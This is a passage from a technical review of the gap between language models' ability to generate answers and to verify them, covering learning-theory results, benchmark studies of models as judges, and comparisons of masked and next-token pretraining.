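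where the last term is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all others. Each step therefore pushes down the score of every token that did not occur, in proportion to its probability. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.38, "Canberra" 0.30 and "the" 0.15 as the next token after a question about Australia's capital, and the text says "Canberra". The gradient is −0.70 for "Canberra", 0.38 for "Sydney" and 0.15 for "the". The most tempting wrong answer gets the strongest push down.

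But the loss also lowers the probability of "the", which could have begun "the city of Canberra". It treats every token that did not occur as a negative example, whether or not it would have been wrong. Over many texts, the increases and decreases also cancel out. If token $v$ follows this context with frequency $q_v$, the average gradient is $p_v-q_v$, which is zero once the model matches the frequency. If "Sydney" comes next in 38% of such texts, training leaves its probability at 0.38. The model therefore learns from these implicit negatives which tokens are rare, and a model that has learned an updated fact may still accept the old answer.

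Rarity can be evidence of error when the learner knows how often a valid string should appear. In the integer game, suppose the examples are drawn at random and the learner knows that −6, if valid, makes up at least 1% of them. If −6 is valid, the chance that it is missing from 1,000 examples is at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Without that knowledge, the learner can't tell whether −6 is invalid or just extremely rare. The same problem arises with a proof that is unusual but correct.

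Pretraining text also contains explicit negatives, such as corrections, critical reviews and marked exams. A marked exam is a correct example of text that also labels errors. In the game, such labels remove the obstacle. Suppose each language consists of every possible statement followed by its correct mark, "right" or "wrong". Two different languages of this kind disagree about at least one mark, so neither is a proper subset of the other. Angluin's condition therefore holds, and a learner can identify the language from ordinary examples without a special loss.

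Real text falls far short of this, because most statements are never marked as correct or incorrect, some marks are wrong, and many errors go unmarked. People probably correct common mistakes more often than rare ones, which would help a model recognize popular misconceptions but not an unusual slip in a long proof. A model can learn from marked errors through next-token training, but only if the text contains enough of them, so the theory is more informative about the data than about the loss.

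### How many examples a verifier needs

Results about finite samples make the argument more concrete. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study verifiers that check a solution step by step. The learner knows a set $H$ of candidate verifiers, one of which is always right. If it trains on solutions whose labels give the first wrong step, then

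$$m=\frac1\epsilon\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

examples are enough for an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on similar solutions, with probability at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is the chance of failure). With about a million candidates ($2^{20}$) and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 5%, this comes to about 340 labelled solutions.

A learner that sees only correct solutions and must never accept a wrong one can need far more examples. Balcan and colleagues divide all possible solutions to one problem into $|H|$ groups, one for each candidate verifier, and each candidate rejects only its group. One group is wrong and the rest are correct, so a correct solution rules out only the candidate that rejects its group. With a million candidates and at most 262,144 correct solutions to learn from, a learned verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions has at least a 1/3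 chance of also accepting some wrong ones.

Allowing some false acceptances doesn't help much in this case. Accepting everything would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, and 340 correct solutions would barely raise that, because they clear only 340 of the million groups. But producing a correct solution only requires repeating one of the examples.

This is a worst case, and other sets of candidate verifiers of the same size are much easier. Suppose there are 20 axioms and each candidate allows a different subset of them, which again gives $2^{20}$ candidates. If the learner accepts only solutions whose axioms have all appeared in its examples, it needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of axioms. Correct examples are enough here because the most cautious verifier that fits them is one of the candidates.

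A learner can also make its own negative examples if it has every correct solution to each training problem, because any departure from them must be wrong. It then again needs only about $\log|H|$ problems. This works only when there are few correct solutions and the learner knows that its list is complete. If each problem has exactly one correct solution and few possible steps, Balcan and colleagues show that producing and verifying are equivalent. One can produce the solution by trying possible next steps until the verifier accepts one, and verify a solution by comparing it with the generator's output.

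Learning to produce needs far fewer examples in the worst case. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that answers a question and then sees a correct answer to it, without being told whether its own was right. The learner starts with a set $R$ of candidate rules for what counts as correct, each with a weight of 1, and picks the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight. After seeing the correct answer, it discards every rule that rejects that answer and doubles the weight of every remaining rule that rejects its own answer.

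Joshi and colleagues prove that the total weight never increases. The true rule's weight doubles with each mistake but can't exceed the starting total of $|R|$, so the learner makes at most $\log_2|R|$ mistakes, or about 20 for a million rules.

This is the finite version of the argument that correct examples favour producing, but it doesn't describe pretraining. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum-likelihood training, which includes next-token training, can fail in the same setting. Suppose every demonstrated answer is 0. A rule that allows only 0 fits the data, and so does a rule that allows both 0 and 1. A model with the best possible likelihood may therefore still answer 1 to a question it hasn't seen. A real network would probably generalise to 0, but maximising likelihood doesn't guarantee it. Maximum likelihood does work well when the demonstrator's way of picking answers comes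 from a small known set.

Even learning to produce can be impossible from correct answers alone when there are infinitely many possible rules. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. Under one rule, B and C are always correct and A is always wrong. Under every other rule, A is always correct, and so is either B or C, depending on the question. If the demonstrator never shows A, the learner can't tell whether A is correct, and it can't predict which of B and C is correct on new questions. But if the learner can try A once and is told whether that was correct, it can answer every later question correctly, by always choosing A if A was correct and always choosing B if it wasn't.

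Hanneke and colleagues also show that learning from demonstrations, even when it works, can take far more examples than learning from verdicts of right or wrong. If questions have up to $\ell$ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed to reach an error rate of $\epsilon$ may grow as $1/\epsilon^{\ell}$, even where $1/\epsilon$ verdicts would be enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. With three correct answers, halving the error rate would take eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many verdicts. Negative feedback can therefore be essential for learning to produce correct answers as well as for learning to judge them.

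A verifier may need very little of it. In *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), the verifier judges solutions one at a time and learns the correct judgment after each. If it may both accept wrong steps and reject correct ones, its number of mistakes grows only with $\log|H|$. If it must never accept a wrong step, it can be forced to reject correct ones $|H|-1$ times, or about a million times in the example. Allowing one false acceptance reduces the worst case for any set of that size to at most 1,447 mistakes in total.

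For the million groups of solutions, one mistake is enough for the verifier to learn which group to reject. It accepts every solution until it is corrected for accepting a wrong one, and then it rejects all solutions from that group.

The verifier also benefits from feedback on its own decisions. Balcan and colleagues compare this with training on records of an expert verifier working with a generator. For the same number of examples, training on the records can increase the false acceptance rate by a factor proportional to the VC dimension, a measure of the flexibility of the set of candidate verifiers. When the learned verifier wrongly rejects a step, the generator may try something it would hardly ever have tried with the expert, so the records contain almost no examples of the errors that follow.

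## Measured gaps between what language models produce and what they can judge

In theory, a model can judge answers better or worse than it produces them. In some experiments, language models wrote good answers but judged answers poorly, while in others they recognised correct answers that they rarely produced. Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things.

### The generative AI paradox

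In 2023, crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to answers written by people, yet the model made mistakes that few people would make. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, suggested that training a model to reproduce expert-like text can make it good at writing such text without making it equally good at understanding it. People usually have to understand something before they can produce it at an expert level. The hypothesis for a task $t$ is

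$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\;\Rightarrow\;u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon$$

where $g$ measures producing and $u$ measures understanding. In words, a person who produces as well as the model will understand clearly better. This compares models with people, so it can be true even of a model that scores higher at understanding than at producing.

In the selective test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions freely and also tried to pick the right answer from a set of candidates. Crowd workers did the picking task too but didn't write answers, so the human score for producing came from their ratings of the datasets' reference answers, which people had written earlier. The 13 datasets covered dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense and inference. On 10 of them, at least one of the two models beat people at producing answers but lost to them at picking,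 and on 7 both models did. But a free answer succeeded if workers found it acceptable, while a pick succeeded only if it was the one reference answer.

Model accuracy depended heavily on the choice of wrong candidates. On XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong ones were about something else, but 19% of the time when they had subtle errors, while people stayed consistently accurate.

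The interrogative test asked models about their own writing. For example, a model wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to pick the summary that fitted its article. The models often made mistakes, and people did better on the same texts. The test is closer to reading comprehension than to judging whether an answer is correct.

West and colleagues ran a similar comparison on images. Midjourney generated the images, and CLIP or OpenCLIP picked the one that matched a description. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 100% to about 69% when the wrong images were close to the description. But CLIP and OpenCLIP were trained contrastively and can't generate images, so their errors can't come from training to generate. Picking was also more accurate than generating here, and the paradox appeared only when the models were compared with people.

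West and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the gap, but they tested none of them. The training objective may contribute because it rewards understanding only where that helps to reproduce the training data. Models may also imitate the general style of many writers at the expense of detail, and developers may favour designs that generate well because customers value generation more.

### Models as graders of trivia answers

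*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2024) compared how well models answer questions with how well they grade answers, instead of comparing models with people. Three models answered 905 trivia questions and then graded other models' answers to the same questions. The last column of the table is a rough benchmark, calculated from how often the graded models were right.

| Judge | Its own answers right | Its verdicts right | Verdicts right if it accepted everything |
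|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | About 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | About 67% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | About 71% |

GPT-4 is the only one of the three models whose verdicts are clearly more accurate than accepting every answer, even though it seems worse at judging than at answering when measured by plain accuracy. PaLM-2 seems better at judging by the same measure, but it would have scored about as well by accepting every answer. Plain accuracy therefore gives the wrong sign for the gap between judging and answering when judging is measured by improvement over accepting everything.

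Oh and colleagues also report each judge's verdicts on the questions it had answered correctly itself. PaLM-2 accepted 1,450 of 1,600 right answers but also 262 of 313 wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 53%. The same calculation gives 59% for GPT-3.5 and 79% for GPT-4. This is the paper's best evidence of poor judgment, since the models accepted wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly.

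However, the conditions were unfavourable to the judges. The prompt limited their replies to a label, so they could not work out their own answer first. The graded models also included Vicuna-13B, a weak model that often added new questions to its answers. GPT-4 judged only 64% of Vicuna-13B's answers correctly, compared with 87% or 88% for the other two models' answers.

Oh and colleagues also find it paradoxical that judges often accepted correct answers to questions they had got wrong. PaLM-2 did so 89% of the time, but it accepted nearly every answer. A more ordinary explanation for GPT-4's rate of 78% is that recognising a name can be easier than recalling it.

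### Gains from a model's own verdicts

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied whether a model's judgments can improve its output, using models that had only been pretrained, at four sizes from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They tested the largest on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, maths problems and code. The answers it rated more than 50% likely to be true (a P(True) above 0.5) were right more often than its answers overall. Its judgments improved when it first saw several of its other answers to the same question. Judgment improved with model size, and the researchers infer that it improved faster than the quality of the answers.

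Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this kind of gain into a definition of the generation-verification gap. A model answers a question many times, a judge scores the answers, and the low-scoring ones are discarded. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all of them. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. Then

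$$\text{gap}=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}-p=\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

With $p=0.4$, $a=0.7$ and $b=0.5$, accuracy rises from 40% to about 48%, a gap of 8 points. The gap is positive whenever $a$ is greater than $b$, that is, when balanced accuracy is above 50%. A positive gap therefore shows only that the judge does better than chance, and even a mediocre judge can have one. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the gap is zero however good the judge is.

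Song and colleagues tested only models without instruction tuning. Each model generated 128 answers per question and then judged them. On maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing from this under almost every method of asking for a verdict. Medium-sized and large models always gained when they reasoned before giving a verdict, but some medium-sized ones gained nothing when the score was just the probability of the word "Correct".

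Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain by the share of answers that were initially wrong. With some readouts, such as a written score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used for next-token pretraining. More pretraining computation therefore went with better use of verdicts, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data. The plain gap showed no such trend.

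Models also judged each other's outputs. A stronger judge gave a larger gap for a given generator, but a stronger generator gave a smaller gap for a given judge because its remaining errors were harder to detect. A model that judges its own outputs is subject to both effects as it grows.

The gain depended heavily on the task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it stayed below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, although the largest answered 41% correctly. On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model improved from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the three smaller ones gained essentially nothing. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check, so complexity theory would suggest a large gap at any model size. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining text contains many examples of people checking maths and few of people checking Sudoku. If so, the data would explain the smaller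 models' failure, but they didn't test this explanation.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had used a similar measure two years earlier in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They compared a model's ability to produce an answer, discriminate between good and bad answers, and write a critique that points out a flaw. They drew two answers from a model and kept the one that the model's own verdicts favoured. If the verdicts carry no information, the chosen answer beats a random one from the same model 50% of the time. Perfect verdicts would raise this to 75%, not counting ties. Because both answers address the same question, the judge can't score well just by telling easy questions from hard ones.

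Saunders and colleagues found that language models were better at judging answers than producing them on every task they could do at all. The tasks were summarising part of a text, adding numbers, solving logical formulas, sorting words alphabetically and answering reading questions. But the researchers had trained these models on labelled examples of judging, so the results show what a next-token model can learn to judge, not what pretraining alone provides.

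The results for critiques were more mixed. On summaries and logical formulas, the models' verdicts were more useful than their critiques, so they could detect bad answers without being able to name the flaw. On addition and reading questions, the critiques were more useful. This comparison slightly favours critiques, because a person or program checked whether each one was valid. When people looked for flaws that others had planted in summaries, they found them 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without.

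### Learning invented facts

The studies so far tested finished models, whose exposure to any given fact is unknown. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre controlled this exposure by inventing 150 facts. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact, then trained a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on the paraphrases. This training included no questions or verdicts about the facts. In the tests, the models could reason before supplying a missing name or judging whether a statement was right.

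All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could verify facts well above chance while its accuracy at producing them was close to zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss fell steadily and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

This can happen under an ordinary next-token loss. Suppose training raises the probability of "Hoibalbali" after a question about the disease from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The model will still almost never produce the name, but a judge given the name could use the millionfold increase. Producing a fact requires the right name to be more probable than every alternative, while verifying it only requires a detectable link between the two names.

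Davidson and colleagues then continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. The loss on the original sentences rose as production collapsed and kept rising after verification had stabilised. So the models' likelihoods and verdicts diverged during training, although both came from the same weights.

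In the last experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in every paraphrase and trained the models on the new versions. The models then produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct, a state the researchers call "multi-verse". Next-token training makes the old answer less likely in these sentences, which is enough to change what the model writes, but none of the new sentences states that the old answer is false.

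These results are strong evidence against the idea that next-token training always teaches models to produce before it teaches them to judge, but they have two limits. First, the models had already been through instruction tuning, which taught them to answer questions about whether something is correct, and they learned the facts after pretraining. Second, the false statements used to test whether the models accepted everything included real names, as in the claim that Hoibalbali cures malaria. These are probably easier to reject than a false pairing of two invented names from the training set.

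### Frontier models and rarely mentioned facts

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in leading models from OpenAI and Google in early 2026. They asked for closing values of the S&P 500, scores of NBA games and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Many sources report the index and few repeat old lottery numbers, so these facts represent different amounts of training data. To create false statements, they shifted index values by up to 2% and game scores by up to ten points, and changed two of the five lottery numbers.

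The results resembled the stages of the controlled experiment. Models could neither produce nor verify the least covered facts. They could verify facts with more coverage much better than they could produce them, and they did both well for facts with the most coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, but when verifying scores it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

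The overall averages are less impressive than they look. GPT 5.4 produced 45% of the facts correctly and had a balanced accuracy of 73%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 65% and 83%. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the facts, judges those perfectly and flips a coin on the rest. Its balanced accuracy is then

$$k+\frac{1-k}{2}=\frac{1+k}{2}$$

The formula gives 72.5% for $k=0.45$ and 82.5% for $k=0.65$, almost exactly the measured values. On average, the raw gap of 18 to 28 points is therefore what one would expect from models that can verify only the facts they can also produce. The basketball result is higher than the formula predicts, with GPT 5.4 reaching 84% instead of 75%. Partial knowledge may explain some of the difference, because someone who roughly remembers a score can reject a wrong one without being able to state the exact one.

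More reasoning barely changed how many facts the models produced or how well they verified statements overall. It did make GPT 5.4 more lenient, accepting 90% of true statements, up from 82%, but rejecting 61% of false ones, down from 64%. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in that family, declined to answer most questions that asked for a less widely reported fact but never declined to judge a statement.

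Davidson and colleagues also tested for the multi-verse state using the weekly Billboard song chart. Models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than a song that had held the same rank a week earlier or later. This may be a trace of earlier facts that later ones replaced, or ordinary confusion between neighbouring dates.

### Judging items and listing them

For computational tasks, the gap's size also depends on what the model has to produce. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fit. A program determined the right answer, so the result could not be distorted by an incomplete answer key.

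| Qwen2.5 model | Judging each word (F1) | Listing the words (F1) | Writing the rule as code (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.999 |
| 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.978 |
| 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.999 |
| 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.48 | – |

F1 again combines the share of the right words a model finds with the share of its choices that are right. Models scored higher at judging than at listing at every size. With lists of numbers and rules such as "is even", they scored 0.94 to 1.00 at judging and 0.66 to 0.79 at listing.

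Writing the list was part of the problem. Of the words the smallest model wrote, 42% weren't among the 15. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the free list with a form with a box to tick for every word, so that the model didn't have to choose which words to copy or when to stop. This helped, but ticking boxes still scored 0.23 to 0.30 lower than judging each word separately.

The last column shows the results when the model wrote a short Python function for the rule instead of listing the words, and a computer ran the function on every word. Writing a function is also producing text token by token, and it gave better results than the model's own verdicts, so the gap is reversed. The 3-billion-parameter model did much better at judging the words than at listing them, and much better still at writing the function.

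Reasoning can have a similar effect, because the model can apply the rule to one word at a time before it writes the list. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 higher at judging words than at listing them. With a little reasoning, the difference fell to 0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Chen and colleagues found a more persistent gap when models wrote tests for computer programs. The models judged whether a given program was correct with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, while rejecting at least 94% of wrong ones. Of the suites examined more closely, all from one model, 70% ran properly but expected wrong results, so they rejected even the reference solution. Reasoning substantially reduced the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 but didn't close it, and didn't help GPT-5.1.

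Models also have trouble noticing what is missing from a list, which requires them to produce the missing item rather than only judge the items present. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys for the word rules, reviewing models detected words that didn't belong 30 percentage points more often than they raised false alarms on clean keys. For missing words the difference was 9 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

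### Why the results point in different directions

Each paper's way of measuring the gap largely determines what a judge with no skill would show, as the next table sets out.

| Source | Measure of the gap | Result for a judge that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | Picking the right answer, compared with people who produce equally well | Judging behind |
| Oh and colleagues | Plain accuracy of verdicts compared with accuracy of answers | Depends on how many graded answers are right |
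| Saunders and colleagues | Gain from keeping the better of two answers | No gap |
| Song and colleagues | Gain from discarding low-scoring answers | No gap |
| Davidson and colleagues | Balanced accuracy compared with accuracy of answers | Judging ahead if fewer than half the answers are right |
| Chen and colleagues | F1 of verdicts compared with F1 of a list or test suite | Depends on how many items belong |

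GPT-4 could therefore be worse than people at picking answers and still judge its own output well enough to improve it. West and colleagues would count this as support for the paradox, while Song and colleagues would report a positive gap. Davidson and colleagues also define a version of their measure that subtracts the best score a judge could get by always giving the same verdict, which removes the advantage of guessing.

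The source of the answers also explains why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions, while Davidson and colleagues found a clear one for some facts. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough for the gap to close. But the models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so this seems plausible only if they knew some facts well and others not at all. A simpler explanation is that Song and colleagues had each model judge only its own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues showed the model the correct answer. If a model can recognise a fact but never produces it, its own answers include no correct one to select, and the measured gap is zero.

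The choice of wrong answers matters just as much. Changing only the wrong candidates lowered GPT-4's score on XSUM from 100% to 19%. Kalai and colleagues' bound covers only random errors, so it has little bearing on subtle ones like these.

Reasoning helps most where a model can compute the answer. It closed GPT-5.1's gap on word lists but hardly changed how well models recalled or verified facts, because thinking longer doesn't supply a missing fact. Trivia judges that may only reply with a label are therefore not comparable to maths judges that reason first.

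Davidson and colleagues sort gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic types, which they expect to have different causes. A factual gap depends on how often the model has seen the fact. A computational gap depends on how hard it is to find an answer and to check it. Aesthetic gaps are the hardest to measure because no answer is objectively correct. Workers often said they preferred GPT-4's answers for their length and elegance, so some of its lead over people in producing answers may reflect style.

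### The objective never varies

These experiments cannot show that next-token training causes poor judgment, because every language model in them was trained that way and none of the experiments compares it with another objective. West and colleagues did include models with contrastive training, but these judged pictures made by a different system and had no next-token counterpart. Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty of listing partly to models writing from left to right without looking ahead, but every model they tested writes that way.

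The experiments changed the gap without changing the training objective. More exposure to a fact first opened a gap in favour of judging and then closed it, and a different readout turned a useless verdict into a useful one. A model with another objective could show the same pattern, so a gap in either direction in a next-token model is not evidence about the objective until someone measures the same gap in a comparable model trained on a different one.

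## Masked and diffusion training compared with next-token training

People have long used masked models such as BERT to classify text, so masked training might also produce better judges. Among the small classifiers that Kasa and colleagues tested, those with masked training did best when labels were plentiful. But masked models usually differ from next-token models in both the loss and the direction of attention, so if they do judge better, either difference could be the reason.

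### Separating the loss from the direction of attention

The jet experiment separated the two by combining masked training with causal attention. Artetxe, Du and colleagues had already done this for text in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (2022). They moved the hidden words to the end of the text and recorded their original positions. The network then processes all the visible words before it predicts a hidden one, even if attention runs only one way. The prediction draws on both sides of the gap, but the vector for each visible word still depends only on earlier words.

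Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens from the same collection. In one test, each model had to pick the missing word from 32 candidates. The masked models compared the candidates' probabilities at the gap. The next-token models put each candidate into the gap and computed the probability of the whole text. The table gives accuracy in per cent by number of parameters.

| Training | Attention | 125 million | 355 million | 6.7 billion |
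|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | One-way | 69.8 | 73.1 | 78.0 |
| Masked | One-way | 69.7 | 73.4 | – |
| Masked | Two-way | 71.0 | 75.0 | 78.7 |

With one-way attention, the two losses gave almost the same accuracy. Two-way attention added about 1.5 points at the two smaller sizes. At 6.7 billion parameters, the masked two-way model still led the next-token model, but only by 0.7 points. The candidates came from the smallest two-way masked model, which may have slightly favoured that design.

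This test measures judgment without fine-tuning, although choosing a missing word is far easier than checking an answer. Artetxe and colleagues also measured how well some of the models predict the next token, but not the purely masked ones. Models trained on both losses at once predicted the next token worse than pure next-token models, and the difference did not shrink with size. Two-way attention improved results after fine-tuning but worsened them on new tasks without fine-tuning.

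### Scoring a text with a masked model

A masked model gives no probability for a whole text, but it can still produce a score for one. The usual method hides one token at a time and adds up the log-probabilities of the real tokens:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with only token $i$ hidden. This sum is called the pseudo-log-likelihood. It takes one pass per token.

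Salazar and colleagues found in 2020 that this score did better than the likelihoods of GPT-2, an early next-token model from OpenAI, on several tasks, including choosing among candidate transcriptions of speech. The masked models and GPT-2 were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss or the attention.

Pseudo-likelihood measures how well the words of a text fit together, which can differ a lot from how likely the text is. Suppose a text names "Wagga Wagga" as the capital of Australia. A next-token model might give the first "Wagga" a probability of 0.0001 and the second 0.98, so the name has a log-probability of −9.23. A masked model predicts each "Wagga" with the other as context, so it might give each a probability of 0.98, for a total of −0.04. If "Canberra" is a single token with a probability of 0.30, it scores −1.20, which is lower than the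 wrong answer. The rest of the sentence may offset this, because "capital" is harder to predict next to "Wagga Wagga". But a judge that uses pseudo-likelihood still needs some correction for names whose parts are easy to predict from each other.

### Matched models after fine-tuning

The most thorough matched comparison is by Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* They trained 38 models, with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters, on the same texts in the same order. The full runs used about 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on twelve datasets, with six learning rates and five random seeds for each. They also tried next-token training for about the first quarter of the steps and masked training for the rest.

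The table shows the results for 610 million parameters, with 40% of tokens hidden in masked training. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | Next-token | Masked | Next-token, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts or pairs of texts | 83.6 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| Labelling names in a text | 92.7 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 42.1 | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Ranking documents for a query | 76.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |

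The gap of almost 21 points in finding answers is misleading because it comes largely from one dataset, ReCoRD, on which the next-token model scored 0.4 and the masked model 39.9. On the other two datasets, the gap averages about 11 points.

MNLI, the classification task most like judging, requires the model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The masked model's lead on MNLI grew from 4 points at 210 million parameters to 12.5 points at 1 billion. But the largest next-token model (71.9%) also did worse than the smallest (74.6%), which suggests a problem with fine-tuning. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with two-way attention. The next-token models had never used it, and they had at most 32,000 examples to adapt to it.

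*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller gaps on the same task, MNLI. Its Ettin suite contains pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same layers, data and training recipe, and differ only in the loss and the direction of attention. Most pairs trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the largest pair on a third of that. Fine-tuning ran for up to four passes through the whole training set. The masked model led by 1.9 to 3.6 points, and at 1 billion parameters it scored 91.8% against 89.9% for the next-token model. With more pretraining and more fine-tuning, most of the next-token model's deficit disappeared.

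Masked training also involves fewer predictions for the same number of tokens. A next-token model makes a prediction at every position, while a masked model with 40% of its tokens hidden makes predictions only for that 40%. This probably explains why next-token training was ahead at first in the experiments of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. After 5,000 of the 42,000 steps, the next-token model averaged 78.6% on classification and the masked model 72.5%.

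The two groups disagree about whether masked training can turn a finished next-token model into an equally good classifier. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave two models another 22,000 steps of masked training, or about 52 billion tokens. The model that started with next-token training then averaged 88.4% on classification, compared with 87.5% for the model trained only with masking. It scored about a point lower at finding answers. These results suggest that next-token training does not permanently damage the network.

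Weller and colleagues converted their next-token models to masked training with 50 billion tokens and got a different result. At 400 million parameters, the converted model scored 87.6% on MNLI, compared with 88.2% for the original next-token model and 91.3% for the model that used masked training from the start. Weller and colleagues suspect that the other group's result depends on having little data, because models learn faster per text early in next-token training.

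There are other possible explanations. Both groups used about 50 billion tokens for the conversion, but this was half the number used in the earlier training in one case and about 2.5% in the other. Weller and colleagues also hid fewer tokens during the conversion and predicted each hidden token from the vector of the position before it. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

### The same models without fine-tuning

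Fine-tuned scores show how much useful information a network's vectors contain and how easily further training can extract it. They don't show how well the pretrained network judges without that training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured only fine-tuned performance and didn't test whether their models could produce answers. *Look Ahead or Look Around?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 finding by Wang and colleagues that masked models do better after fine-tuning, but next-token models do better without it.

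Weller and colleagues tested their model pairs without fine-tuning, on both choosing and producing answers. To make a masked model write, they put three masks at the end of the text, filled in the first, and repeated this. The table gives three of the results as percentages.

| Test | Masked, 400 million | Next-token, 400 million | Masked, 1 billion | Next-token, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
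| ARC: choosing an answer to a science question | 35.6 | 33.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |
| WinoGender: choosing whom a pronoun refers to | 70.3 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 56.7 |
| TriviaQA: writing an answer to a trivia question | 6.4 | 18.3 | 7.6 | 29.3 |

The masked models were far worse at writing answers but much better at choosing whom a pronoun refers to, a task where guessing scores 50%. This is roughly what one would expect if next-token training favours producing over judging, but the tests cover different material, and the masked models had to write in a way their training had not prepared them for. On ARC, the masked model was slightly ahead at 400 million parameters and slightly behind at 1 billion.

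The advantage on WinoGender appeared only in models that used two-way attention both throughout training and during the test. A next-token model that switched to masked training and two-way attention for 50 billion tokens scored only 55.1%, and a masked model that switched to next-token training and causal attention dropped from 70.3% to 54.0%. Understanding a pronoun depends heavily on the words around it, which may matter less for checking a fact.

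One result seems to show an effect of training history alone. Weller and colleagues compared two models with 1 billion parameters that both ended up predicting the next token with causal attention. One used next-token training from the start, while the other used masked training first. The second model scored 37.0% against 27.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 18.9% against 32.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It also scored 7 points lower on ARC, which is multiple-choice like MMLU. Masked training therefore seems to have made the model worse at producing answers, but the results don't show a general advantage in choosing them.

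### A theoretical explanation

Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why masked training should help with classification. They build a matrix with a row for every context and a column for every token that the model might have to predict. Each entry records how often that context and that token occur together, after some rescaling. With a simplified loss, pretraining amounts to approximating this matrix with vectors of $t$ numbers. If one then freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on its vectors, the classifier's error is at most

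$$c_1\sum_{j>t}\lambda_j^2+c_2\,\alpha$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the matrix's $j$-th largest singular value and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The singular values after the first $t$ measure what the vectors cannot capture. The other term, $\alpha$, is the chance that a context and the token it predicts belong to different classes.

The singular values are small when contexts are well connected, that is, when different contexts of the same class often share target tokens. Next-token training connects contexts less because each context has a single target position. In the paper's toy example, every class has its own set of possible tokens for each position. The target of a three-token context always comes from the fourth set and that of a four-token context from the fifth, so the two never share a target. Masked training chooses target positions at random, so different contexts often share targets.

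For texts of 10 tokens with $r$ classes, next-token training has $10r$ singular values equal to 1. If masked training hides half the tokens, only $r$ singular values equal 1 and the other $9r$ equal 1/3. With vectors of $r$ numbers, the first term of the bound is one ninth as large for masked training as for next-token training.

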